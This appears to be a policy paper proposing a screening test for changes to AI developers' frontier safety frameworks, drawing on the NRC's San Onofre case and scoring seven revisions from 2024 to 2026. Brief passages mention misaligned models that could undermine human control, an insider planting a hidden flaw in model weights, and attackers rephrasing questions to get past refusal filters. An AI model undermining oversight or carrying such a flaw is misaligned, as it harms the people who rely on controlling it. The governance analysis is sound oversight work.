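A developer that promises a "robust" filter from the start will never have to explain a drop from 99% to 95%. Many existing commitments are similarly vague. Stelling and colleagues found that companies tend to commit to developing safeguards instead of specifying them in advance, and that all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept. The science is young, which may be reason enough for the vagueness. But a screening test would give developers another reason to stay vague, because every precise commitment would mean more work for anyone who later wants to change it.

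One remedy is for the developer to publish, with each commitment, an example of a breach, such as releasing a model when the filter has stopped only 98 of 100 attack requests. If nobody can think of a breach, the commitment would go on a public list of those with no testable content. Zhu traced 69 commitments from version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so the work would take one person less than two weeks. The list would embarrass a developer that made vague commitments, but wouldn't force it to make them precise. A regulator could require minimum content, drawn from existing frameworks. A company that matched the highest-scoring company on each of Stelling and colleagues' criteria would score 54%, three times the median.

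A developer can also change how its framework works in practice without changing the text. Anthropic's new tests in 2024 and its reading of its research threshold in a share filing both resemble this. A yearly statement of current practice and interpretations, signed by a named official, would bring such changes into the baseline, but only if someone reads it. Nuclear plants send the NRC regular updates to their safety reports, and NRC project managers are supposed to review each one within 90 days. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Oversight of Licensee's Use of 10 CFR 50.59 Process* (2014), managers in two branches had reviewed only five of the 21 most recent updates on time, and nine reviews came more than a year after the update arrived.

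### Shaping the list of changes

Anthropic's promise to pause loosened over several versions, much like the warning level in the table. The second baseline shows the total change, but the developer then has to defend earlier steps again, including ones it explained honestly at the time.

Moving a commitment can be harder to spot than deleting it, because the developer can truthfully say that it still exists. Of the eight relocated commitments that Zhu could check against a developer's account, six were not identified there. One case involved Anthropic's plans for security audits, which its account of version 3.0 does not connect to its compliance framework.

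Meta's second framework shows how easily a reader could miss a weakening in a long revision. Zhu counted 81 material changes, of which 57 were additions, 13 were strengthenings and 11 were weakenings. Many of the additions may be valuable, and nothing suggests that Meta wrote them to hide the weakenings. But another developer could easily do this on purpose. A reviewer who has labeled every change can list the weakenings first with almost no extra work. The developer could mislabel a change, but an outsider can check the label in a few minutes by comparing two short passages.

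### Answering the questions

Developers often call an edit a clarification because they believe it is one. The person who wrote the edit knows what they meant, so they are unlikely to think of a case where the new wording permits something the old wording did not. Someone who did not draft the edit should therefore look for such a case.

The same problem affects every screening question that authors answer about their own work. Nuclear licensees normally answer their screening questions with little outside checking, and at San Onofre this went badly enough that the NRC later examined the answers closely.

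### The San Onofre steam generators

The San Onofre nuclear plant, on the southern California coast, had two working reactors with two steam generators each. In a steam generator, hot radioactive water flows through thousands of thin tubes and boils the clean water around them. The original generators were wearing out, so the plant's owner, Southern California Edison, ordered replacements from Mitsubishi Heavy Industries in a project expected to cost about $680 million. Each new generator had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350 and was nearly 24 tons heavier.

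Edison told the NRC in 2006 that it intended to make the replacement under 10 CFR 50.59, the rule that lets a plant make some changes without approval. The environmental group Friends of the Earth pointed out, in comments summarized in the NRC's *Director's Decision Under 10 CFR 2.206*, that one of Edison's specifications required the supplier to provide an engineering evaluation justifying the use of this rule. The specification therefore set the evaluation's conclusion before the supplier carried it out.

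Three senior officials at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission saw no safety or compliance problem in designing a change so that it needs no approval (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation*). They have a point, since a developer that rewrites a draft to avoid weakening a safeguard has done what a screening test is meant to encourage. It is riskier to ask the person who designed the change to also justify the conclusion that it needs no approval.

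Edison sought approval for related changes to its technical specifications, and the NRC granted it in 2009. For everything else, Edison relied on its own screening. It sent three items to full evaluation, all changes in methods of analysis. In that evaluation, Edison marked the first seven of the rule's eight criteria "N/A" and answered "no" to the eighth, which covers methods.

In 2009, three NRC inspectors looked at the evaluation for the first reactor as one of 35 items in a routine inspection. The inspector assigned to it was on roughly his second such inspection and spent two or three days on the evaluation. The team found no problems.

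On 31 January 2012, after 11 months of operation, a tube leaked in one of the second reactor's new generators, and operators shut the reactor down. The estimated dose to a member of the public was 0.00005 millirem, and the yearly limit was 100 millirem. Inspections then found that more than 100 tubes had worn against each other, and eight failed pressure tests. The other reactor, already shut down for refueling, had less severe wear.

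The flow of steam and water had made the tubes vibrate. Because of a design error, conditions inside the generators were harsher than Mitsubishi's computer model had predicted. Mitsubishi's consultants had raised concerns about the model, but the NRC (2013) found that the company "did not rigorously evaluate" all of them. Edison closed both reactors permanently in June 2013.

### Was the screening wrong?

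Parts of Edison's written evaluation were inadequate. Edison had switched from ANSYS to ABAQUS, another program for analyzing stress in the reactor's cooling system, and treated this as an adjustment to an existing method. NRC inspectors decided that ABAQUS was a new method, so Edison should have addressed whether the agency had approved it for that use. They recorded a minor violation.

The NRC (2016) also stated that Edison had failed to identify at least 14 other changed methods that needed evaluation. The agency took no enforcement action, because the issue arose after Edison had decided to close the plant. Two years earlier, the acting head of the NRC's reactor office had said the agency lacked the information to tell whether the screening should have described those changes. He noted that the rule does not require licensees to document their screening.

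The NRC never settled the separate question of whether Edison needed approval for the replacement. Dapas and colleagues concluded that going ahead without an amendment was consistent with the rule. A former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that, in hindsight, Edison should have asked for one. The acting head of the reactor office said he could not conclude either way. The decision that switching to ABAQUS needed no approval is also doubtful, because the inspectors relied on approval for "similar" applications, while the rule requires approval for the "intended" one. Friends of the Earth had petitioned the NRC to make Edison apply for an amendment, but in 2015 the agency declared the request moot because the plant had closed.

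The screening was therefore defective, but its conclusion is still disputed. The known defects did not cause the tube damage, which came from the flawed design. San Onofre's safety report did not describe how engineers had modeled the flow in the original generators. One senior inspector explained that Edison could not depart from a method that was not in the report. An AI framework that omits a test or barely describes it has the same weakness, whether or not anyone intended it.

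NRC officials also disagreed about whether a full licensing review would have caught the design error. A former regional administrator thought reviewers would have asked why the design accepted up to 95% steam by volume when no other plant exceeded 90%. The acting head of the reactor office doubted they would have found the error.

The failure at San Onofre does not discredit self-screening. Since 1989, 53 of the 65 American plants with steam generators had replaced them under this rule, and NRC managers knew of no comparable trouble elsewhere. The case supports checking a company's answers more than it supports requiring approval of every change.

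### After the answers

A developer gains little by bundling a change with improvements, because the reviewer ignores improvements during screening and the conditions on offsets limit their use afterward. The choice of reviewers matters more. At San Onofre, the board that checked the plant's 50.59 evaluations reported to plant management. Independent reviewers would help, but Mitsubishi's consultants raised relevant concerns and still did not prevent the error. A developer should therefore have to publish a reply to each concern its reviewers raise. This might take a few days, and it would let readers see whether the developer had ignored a warning.

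No developer appears to have an emergency route like the one proposed here, so there is no record of one being abused. The proposed route's weakness is that a suspension can last 35 days, which is long enough to launch a model. If the utility developer suspended its filter rule and published a model's weights on day 3, restoring the rule on day 36 would protect nobody, because the weights would already be public. The route should cover only services that are already running, and using it again for the same commitment within a year should require approval.

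A developer could also weaken the test by clearing its own flags too easily for a year and then citing that record to justify narrowing a question. The outside re-examination of cleared changes guards against this.

The guidance on how to answer the questions also needs protection. While reviewing San Onofre, NRC staff found a potentially misleading sentence in NEI's guidelines for applying 10 CFR 50.59. According to Dapas and colleagues, licensees could take it to mean that they should compare a revised method with the previous revision, even if the safety report contained an older one. A method could then drift from the approved baseline in small steps. The sentence had been in the guidelines for more than 14 years. Edison had quoted it, though the NRC staff did not think it had caused the evaluation's shortcomings.

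### Gaming or honest error

People who write changelogs usually organize them by theme, so they might report that safeguards have become "less prescriptive" without noticing that one of the affected sentences guaranteed 30 days of logs. Zhu checked 392 material changes against developers' accounts. For 134 of them, about a third, the account mentioned the general area but did not identify the change.

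Zhu compares this with the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger. In her account, no part of the organization could see all of its deviations because the work was specialized. This would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why developers identified a smaller share of weakenings than of strengthenings. Zhu explains that difference using research on organizations that display one set of rules and work by another, which would have reason to say less about unfavorable changes. He does not conclude that developers left these changes out intentionally.

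The evidence for this second explanation is weak. The gap between the two shares nearly disappears if partial mentions count, and it was reversed in Anthropic's first revision. Authors who think in themes could have produced this pattern without hiding anything.

Trying to prove a motive can also delay a ruling on the simpler question of whether an answer was right. In 2012 the NRC began investigating whether an Edison employee had willfully given inspectors incomplete information. The former deputy regional head said his office could not rule on whether Edison had violated 10 CFR 50.59, partly because an investigation into willful violation was open. The NRC ended the investigation in May 2014, almost a year after the plant closed, without substantiating the allegation.

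### Checks that work without proof of motive

Random re-screening by outsiders can catch both mistakes and attempts to game the test. In the earlier example of 100 changes, the reviewer answered "no" to 62, two of which did weaken protection. If outsiders re-screened 20 of the 62 at random, they would have a 54% chance of picking at least one of the two. If the developer also answered "no" to eight more changes that weakened protection, ten of the 70 "no" answers would be wrong, and the chance of picking at least one would rise to 97%. But if only one of the 62 answers were wrong, the outsiders would miss it about two times in three.

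Random checks are good at exposing a developer that games the test repeatedly, but they are likely to miss a single crucial edit. Outsiders should also re-screen every "no" on the questions about safeguards and decision-making power, the two that can lead to approval. If two people spend half an hour on each change, a random sample of 20 takes 20 person-hours.

NRC inspectors instead choose what the agency calls a "smart" sample, the items that seem most important. This makes good use of limited time, but a company may be able to predict the choice, and the results can't be used to estimate how often its answers are wrong overall. At San Onofre the inspectors selected the right evaluation but missed the omissions, as did an NRC specialist who reviewed it after the leak. He checked that the changes Edison had listed appeared in the updated safety report, but not that every change in the report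 appeared on Edison's list.

A sample drawn only from the developer's list will miss any changes the developer left out, so outsiders checking an AI framework should draw part of their sample from the old and new texts. They could pick 20 passages at random, find what has changed in each and see whether the list includes it. This takes longer than checking the listed answers.

If an outsider's answer differs from the developer's, the change should go to full evaluation, with no penalty. The difference does not prove that the developer was wrong, as the disagreements within the NRC show. If outsiders disagree with more than one answer in ten, they should re-screen the rest. These consequences follow automatically, so nobody has to accuse anyone of cheating.

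The other check is to publish every answer, with a sentence of reasoning, before the change takes effect. Edison formally submitted its screening and evaluation to the NRC only in February 2013, a year after the leak. The NRC Office of the Inspector General found the 14 missing methods by comparing the screening with the safety report. This required no access to the equipment or to Mitsubishi's model. NRC experts who read the document also noticed unsupported claims, including that the new materials were "a vast improvement". Outsiders with both texts could have raised these points before installation.

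Publishing some answers would reveal how a developer protects its model weights, and lawyers might make others too bland to be useful. The developer could withhold security details from the public, but it should still publish whether it answered "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and give the outside re-screeners its full reasoning.

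## The test applied to revisions from 2024 to 2026

For now, the screening test can be tried only on revisions that developers have already made, and this trial covers seven of them. The questions stay the same throughout, even where a different question might have worked better. The answers use only what was public when each revision appeared, so they don't take into account anything a developer did later.

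The seven revisions include three that the test should treat lightly, because a test that treats every revision alike is useless. Anthropic made only five material changes in its version 3.1, most of Meta's changes in its second framework were additions, and Google DeepMind strengthened more commitments than it weakened in its version 3.1.

The trial's main weakness is that the questions were written with knowledge of these revisions, so the test should do well on them. For example, the question on safety buffers counts the removal of a number as a flag because DeepMind and xAI had removed numbers. OpenAI's coming rewrite of its Preparedness Framework would make a fairer trial, since nobody outside the company appears to have seen it.

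### Results for the seven revisions

The counts in the table come from Zhu, and "weaker" includes commitments that a developer removed or relocated. One change is enough for a "yes", and "unclear" means that the public texts are not enough to answer the question. The path shown is the strictest that any of a developer's changes would take if the developer's full evaluation did not clear that change. Meta's row covers only its release rule, so a dash means that the question was not scored, not that Meta passed.

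| Revision | Material changes | Weaker | Stronger | Added | Could a capability go undetected? | Thinner buffer? | Weaker safeguards? | Shift in who decides or checks? | Path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 47 | 10 | 22 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approval |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 4 | 26 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Approval |
| Anthropic 3.0 to 3.1 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | Unclear | Yes | No | Unclear | External review |
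| OpenAI Beta to 2 | 42 | 30 | 2 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Approval |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 10 | 11 | Yes | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | External review |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 13 | 57 | – | – | Unclear | – | External review |
| xAI December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | 10 | 10 | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Approval |

The table has no column for the question about new routes to harm because it added no flags beyond those from the other questions. Such routes usually come from new practices, such as letting AI agents maintain servers, and developers rarely describe those practices in a framework. A reviewer may need information from inside the company to answer the question.

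The test's answers for Anthropic are based on changes such as the longer testing interval in version 2.0, the narrower promise to delay in version 3.0 and the redefined research threshold in version 3.1. The revisions by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI show more of how the test works.

### OpenAI's rewrite of the Beta

When OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework (Beta) in April 2025, it weakened, removed or relocated 30 commitments and strengthened 2. On Zhu's strict reading, OpenAI identified 11 of those 30 changes in its changelog.

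One unannounced edit reduced the safety buffer for biological and chemical weapons. In the Beta, OpenAI rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, even a weak one. OpenAI called a weak novel threat "a leading indicator for catastrophic new threats", for which vaccines and other defenses might not exist. In version 2, OpenAI limits the High level to models that help novices create known threats. Help for experts counts only at the Critical level, and only if the new threat is "highly dangerous".

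A model might enable experts to develop a weak new pathogen but give novices no useful help. The Beta required OpenAI to have safeguards before releasing such a model. The same model is below the High threshold in version 2, so OpenAI has lost a warning that experts might soon be able to make a more dangerous one.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion. Under the Beta, it could deploy a model only if the risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, which ruled out a model as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent". Version 2 has no such limit. OpenAI announced the change, saying that persuasion does not meet its criteria for severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions across society. It now relies partly on banning customers from using its tools for political campaigning, which, unlike the old rule, does not limit what OpenAI can deploy. The answer on safeguards is therefore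 "yes", even if the decision was sensible.

OpenAI also narrowed its search for unfamiliar dangers. In the Beta, it promised to look continually for "unknown unknowns", meaning kinds of catastrophic risk it had not yet identified. Under version 2, it reviews its tracked categories periodically or when it learns something significant. To be tracked, a danger must meet five criteria, one of which is that OpenAI can measure it. A danger that nobody knows how to measure can at best become a research category, which has no capability thresholds.

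Several smaller edits reduced the board's role. The company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group under both versions, but it promised to consult the board only in the Beta. Under the Beta, the board would also receive monthly reports, and directors would receive other documents "without needing to proactively ask". Under version 2, a board committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports, but directors who have to ask for a report must first know that there is something to ask about.

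OpenAI also weakened the procedure for changing the framework. Under the 2023 Beta, a team that wanted a change had to submit the new wording with a summary of the evidence for and against it. Under version 2, the advisory group reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation, but nobody has to present the opposing evidence. The earlier requirement was one element of a screening test, and the changelog does not mention that OpenAI dropped it.

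At least one edit clearly made the framework stricter. In the Beta, one way for a model to reach the Critical level in cybersecurity was to find and exploit unknown flaws "across all software projects". In version 2, finding and exploiting them in "many hardened real-world critical systems" is enough. Any model that met the old definition also meets the new one, so OpenAI could have made this change immediately under the test.

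Another change fits none of the questions well. The Beta called for emergency drills, recommending at least one a year, so that staff could practice responding to a fast-moving danger. OpenAI announced that it was giving drills lower priority and would instead keep attacking and assessing its own safeguards. Those attacks can reveal that a filter fails, but they don't test whether staff can reach the chief executive at night. One reviewer might count drills as a required safeguard, while another might answer "no" to every question. A later version of the test should include a question about whether the change would slow the developer's response in an emergency.

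### Google DeepMind's version 3.1

DeepMind's April 2026 revision weakened 6 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 11. Applying the questions to it tests whether they reveal a few weakenings among many improvements.

Some of the improvements depend on very small edits. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind would accept the risk from a model at a critical capability level "if, for example," safeguards had reduced the risk enough and the weights were secure enough. Google DeepMind deleted "for example" in version 3.1, so the conditions, which had been only illustrations, now apply in every case. It also extended its security measures beyond theft of the weights to unauthorized modification, which would include an employee planting a hidden flaw in a model without copying it.

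DeepMind's rules for misaligned models, which might undermine human control, became stricter in version 3.1, even though the only level for this risk is now "tracked" rather than "critical". Version 3.0 had critical levels, but DeepMind called them exploratory and attached no conditions to them. Under version 3.1, a model that reaches the tracked level cannot go into external use or high-risk internal use until DeepMind judges that safeguards have made the risk acceptable, or that the model is very unlikely to have the dangerous tendencies.

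The clearest flag concerns updated models. Under version 3.0, DeepMind reassessed an update if it had meaningful new capabilities or performed materially better. DeepMind explained that such improvements might undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. Version 3.1 made this explanation a second condition, so an update now needs a full assessment only if DeepMind also believes the improvement could undermine those reasons.

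Suppose an update makes a model twice as good at programming, but DeepMind believes the last assessment left a wide safety margin. The old rule required DeepMind to check that belief with a new risk assessment, while the new one lets it rely on the belief, perhaps after lighter tests that it "may" run. A dangerous capability could therefore go undetected for longer.

Two other edits to the same procedure tighten it. DeepMind now compares each update with the last version that it fully assessed, so a series of small improvements will eventually add up to a large one. It also removed a clause that ended its duty to reassess a model once it deployed a more capable one. DeepMind could cite both edits as offsets in its full evaluation.

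A third edit could make the framework stricter or looser. Version 3.0 required safeguards for "large scale" internal use of models at a critical level for AI research, and version 3.1 requires them for "high-risk" internal use. The change might add coverage for five copies of a model with access to the training systems and drop it for ten thousand copies that summarize research papers. DeepMind could avoid any loss of coverage by requiring safeguards for internal use that is either large scale or high-risk.

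On Zhu's strict reading, the company's own account identified eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* reports that DeepMind issued no press release for this version. However, the post that announced version 3.0 (Google DeepMind, 2025) now includes a note on the new tracked levels.

### xAI's revision without an account

xAI's June 2026 framework came with no changelog or announcement. The previous December, xAI had written that its framework complied with California's law, which requires large developers to justify material modifications. In June, it weakened, removed or relocated 24 commitments, strengthened 10 and added 10. The table compares the December and June texts.

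| Subject | December 2025 | June 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous biology and chemistry questions | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | No figure; xAI must judge the risk acceptable | Flag: safeguards |
| Tests for weapons knowledge | xAI "utilizes" named public benchmarks | xAI "may utilize public and internal benchmarks" | Flag: detection |
| Theft of model information | Security is sufficient to stop a motivated non-state actor | A documented goal identifies the attackers, including states and insiders | Mixed; flag: safeguards |
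| Staff reports of noncompliance | Anonymous, with protection from retaliation | "Employee escalation" | Flag: who can check |
| Internal checks | Risk owners are responsible for periodic audits | "Ongoing legal and compliance reviews" | Flag: who can check |
| Release despite a bad benchmark result | Possible if the benefits outweigh the risks | Only if xAI judges the risks acceptable | No flag if benefits no longer count |
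| Full risk assessment | No minimum frequency | At least once a year | No flag |

The removal of the limit on dangerous answers is the most important change. xAI had developed a set of restricted questions with the biosecurity organization SecureBio, and a model that answered 1 in 10 of them would have failed. The June framework has no numerical limit that this model would fail. The answer rate matters because an attacker can rephrase a question and try again. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, ten attempts have a 40% chance of producing at least one answer. At 10% per attempt, the chance rises to 65%.

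xAI might still reject such a model under its new rule on acceptable risk. But the company could count a model's benefits when it applies that rule. If it did, the December exception for beneficial releases would survive inside the new rule.

The change to security is harder to judge. In December, xAI claimed that its security could stop a motivated attacker without state backing. In June, it promised a document that lists a wider range of attackers, and said it had based its security on a US government standard. The new text covers more threats, but in it xAI no longer claims that the protection is sufficient against any of them. A reviewer would record this as a weakening that includes some strengthening.

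Some safeguards that seem to have been dropped appear elsewhere in the revised text. The December list of safeguards included filters for weapons of mass destruction and "cyberterrorism", while the June list mentions only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. But in a separate section of the June text on hacking, xAI promises moderation filters, monitoring and tests against jailbreaks. In December, xAI had relied on training and instructing its models to refuse hacking requests, because outside tests had found them less skilled at hacking than a human professional. The June text is therefore stricter on hacking, but a reviewer who compared only the two lists would wrongly conclude that it was weaker.

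### How the results compare with other assessments

Stelling and colleagues also compared successive versions of the DeepMind and xAI frameworks. They found that some commitments appeared to have weakened without clear justification, and they examined how losing detail or strength affected the companies' scores. Their study dates from December 2025, so it covers earlier revisions than the trial does.

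Zhu's counts for those earlier revisions show the same direction as Stelling and colleagues' results. DeepMind weakened 17 commitments and strengthened 7 in version 3.0, and xAI weakened 17 and strengthened 10 in August 2025. The confirmation is only partly independent, because Zhu took some of the examples that guided his coding from Stelling and colleagues' tables. DeepMind's direction then reversed in version 3.1. The outside commentary on that version also describes it as an improvement, mainly because of the tracked levels and a higher security standard, but says that DeepMind still relies on its own judgment with little outside accountability.

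The two methods can give different results for the same clause. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies score near zero on commitments to look for unknown risks. The screening test flags OpenAI for narrowing such a commitment, but it would not flag a company that had never made one.

The test makes OpenAI's revision look worse than some commentators judged it to be. According to one outside assessment, version 2 has a more sensible structure than the Beta. That view is compatible with 30 weakenings, because OpenAI also added reports on whether its safeguards work, a detailed list of required security practices and a yearly review of the framework. Some of the Beta's promises were more precise, but OpenAI described many of the Beta's levels as speculative.

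In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, thezvi takes a less favorable view, objecting that the framework applies only to specific, measurable dangers that meet all five criteria. He also thinks OpenAI is too confident that ordinary layers of safeguards will be enough at the High level and probably even at the Critical level. His first objection matches the flag on the search for unknown risks. The second is about whether the approach is adequate, which a comparison of two texts cannot settle.

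### Where two careful scorers would differ

Zhu's checks suggest how often careful readers disagree. He had language models repeat the coding three times, and at least one run differed from his labels on 249 of the 710 commitments. He re-examined those 249, then had fresh copies of the model code them without seeing his answers. They agreed with him in 93% of cases on whether a change was material, but in only 83% on the label, such as "weakened" or "removed".

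Most of this disagreement hardly affects the totals. After all the corrections, the share of traced changes that weakened, removed or relocated a commitment fell only from 77% to 75%. But a revision's path can depend on one clause, so a different answer about that clause can matter more than dozens of changed labels.

Three of the seven paths are uncertain for this reason. If Meta's old rule kept every high-risk model inside the company, its new rule clearly weakens a safeguard and needs approval. DeepMind's revision also needs approval if a scorer decides that "high-risk" exempts large internal deployments that the old wording covered. In the other direction, a scorer might answer "unclear" on xAI's safeguards because xAI could be applying a stricter standard in private. xAI's revision would then go to external review.

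A strict scorer would therefore send six of the seven revisions for approval, while a lenient one would send only three. Both would send Anthropic's two large revisions and OpenAI's rewrite.

### Does the test separate the revisions?

In one sense, the test fails the trial because it flags all seven revisions. It does put the three that warrant lighter treatment on the lighter path. Choosing three revisions at random would pick the same three once in 35 tries. But that figure means little because whoever wrote the questions already knew the cases, and two of the three light results depend on close readings.

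If one change that needs outside review is enough to flag a revision, large revisions will almost always be flagged. Suppose each material change has a 5% chance of needing outside review, independently of the others. A revision with 5 changes then has a 23% chance of containing at least one that needs it. The chance rises to 75% with 27 changes and 98% with 81, so Meta's revision would almost certainly be flagged even if it were excellent.

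The test distinguishes revisions better by the share of each one's changes that it delays. Weakened, removed or relocated commitments make up 14% of Meta's material changes and 22% of DeepMind's, but between 55% and 71% for the four revisions on the approval path. If the test flagged only those changes, DeepMind would write 6 evaluations and could make its other 21 changes immediately, while Anthropic would write 56 evaluations for version 3.0. These evaluation counts are minimums, because some additions contain exceptions and would also need an evaluation.

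Anthropic's version 3.1 does not fit this pattern. Four of its five changes are weakenings, the highest share of any revision, but five changes are too few for the share to mean much. Anthropic could probably clear some of the flags in its own evaluation, without involving outsiders, by stating which way it meant two of the changes to work.

### Flags that outside review might have changed

Nobody can know what reviewers would have achieved, but some of the flagged changes were easy to fix. OpenAI could have adopted the new structure and still kept weak new biological threats as a warning sign, continued to send documents to the board automatically, and kept the requirement to present evidence against a framework change. Reviewers would also have had good grounds to ask for these measures, because OpenAI itself had explained the value of the warning sign.

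Reviewers could have asked xAI for the old test alongside the new judgment. The restricted questions already existed, so xAI could have run them on its next model and published the share it answered. A rate of 1 in 50 would make the loss of the limit less worrying, but if the model answered 1 in 5, xAI would have to explain why it now considered that acceptable.

Outside reviewers would probably have had less influence on OpenAI's decision about persuasion or Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause. Each company had considered its decision and published its reasons, so a critical report might have added little to what it knew. An approval body could have refused either change or attached conditions, such as continued testing for persuasion.
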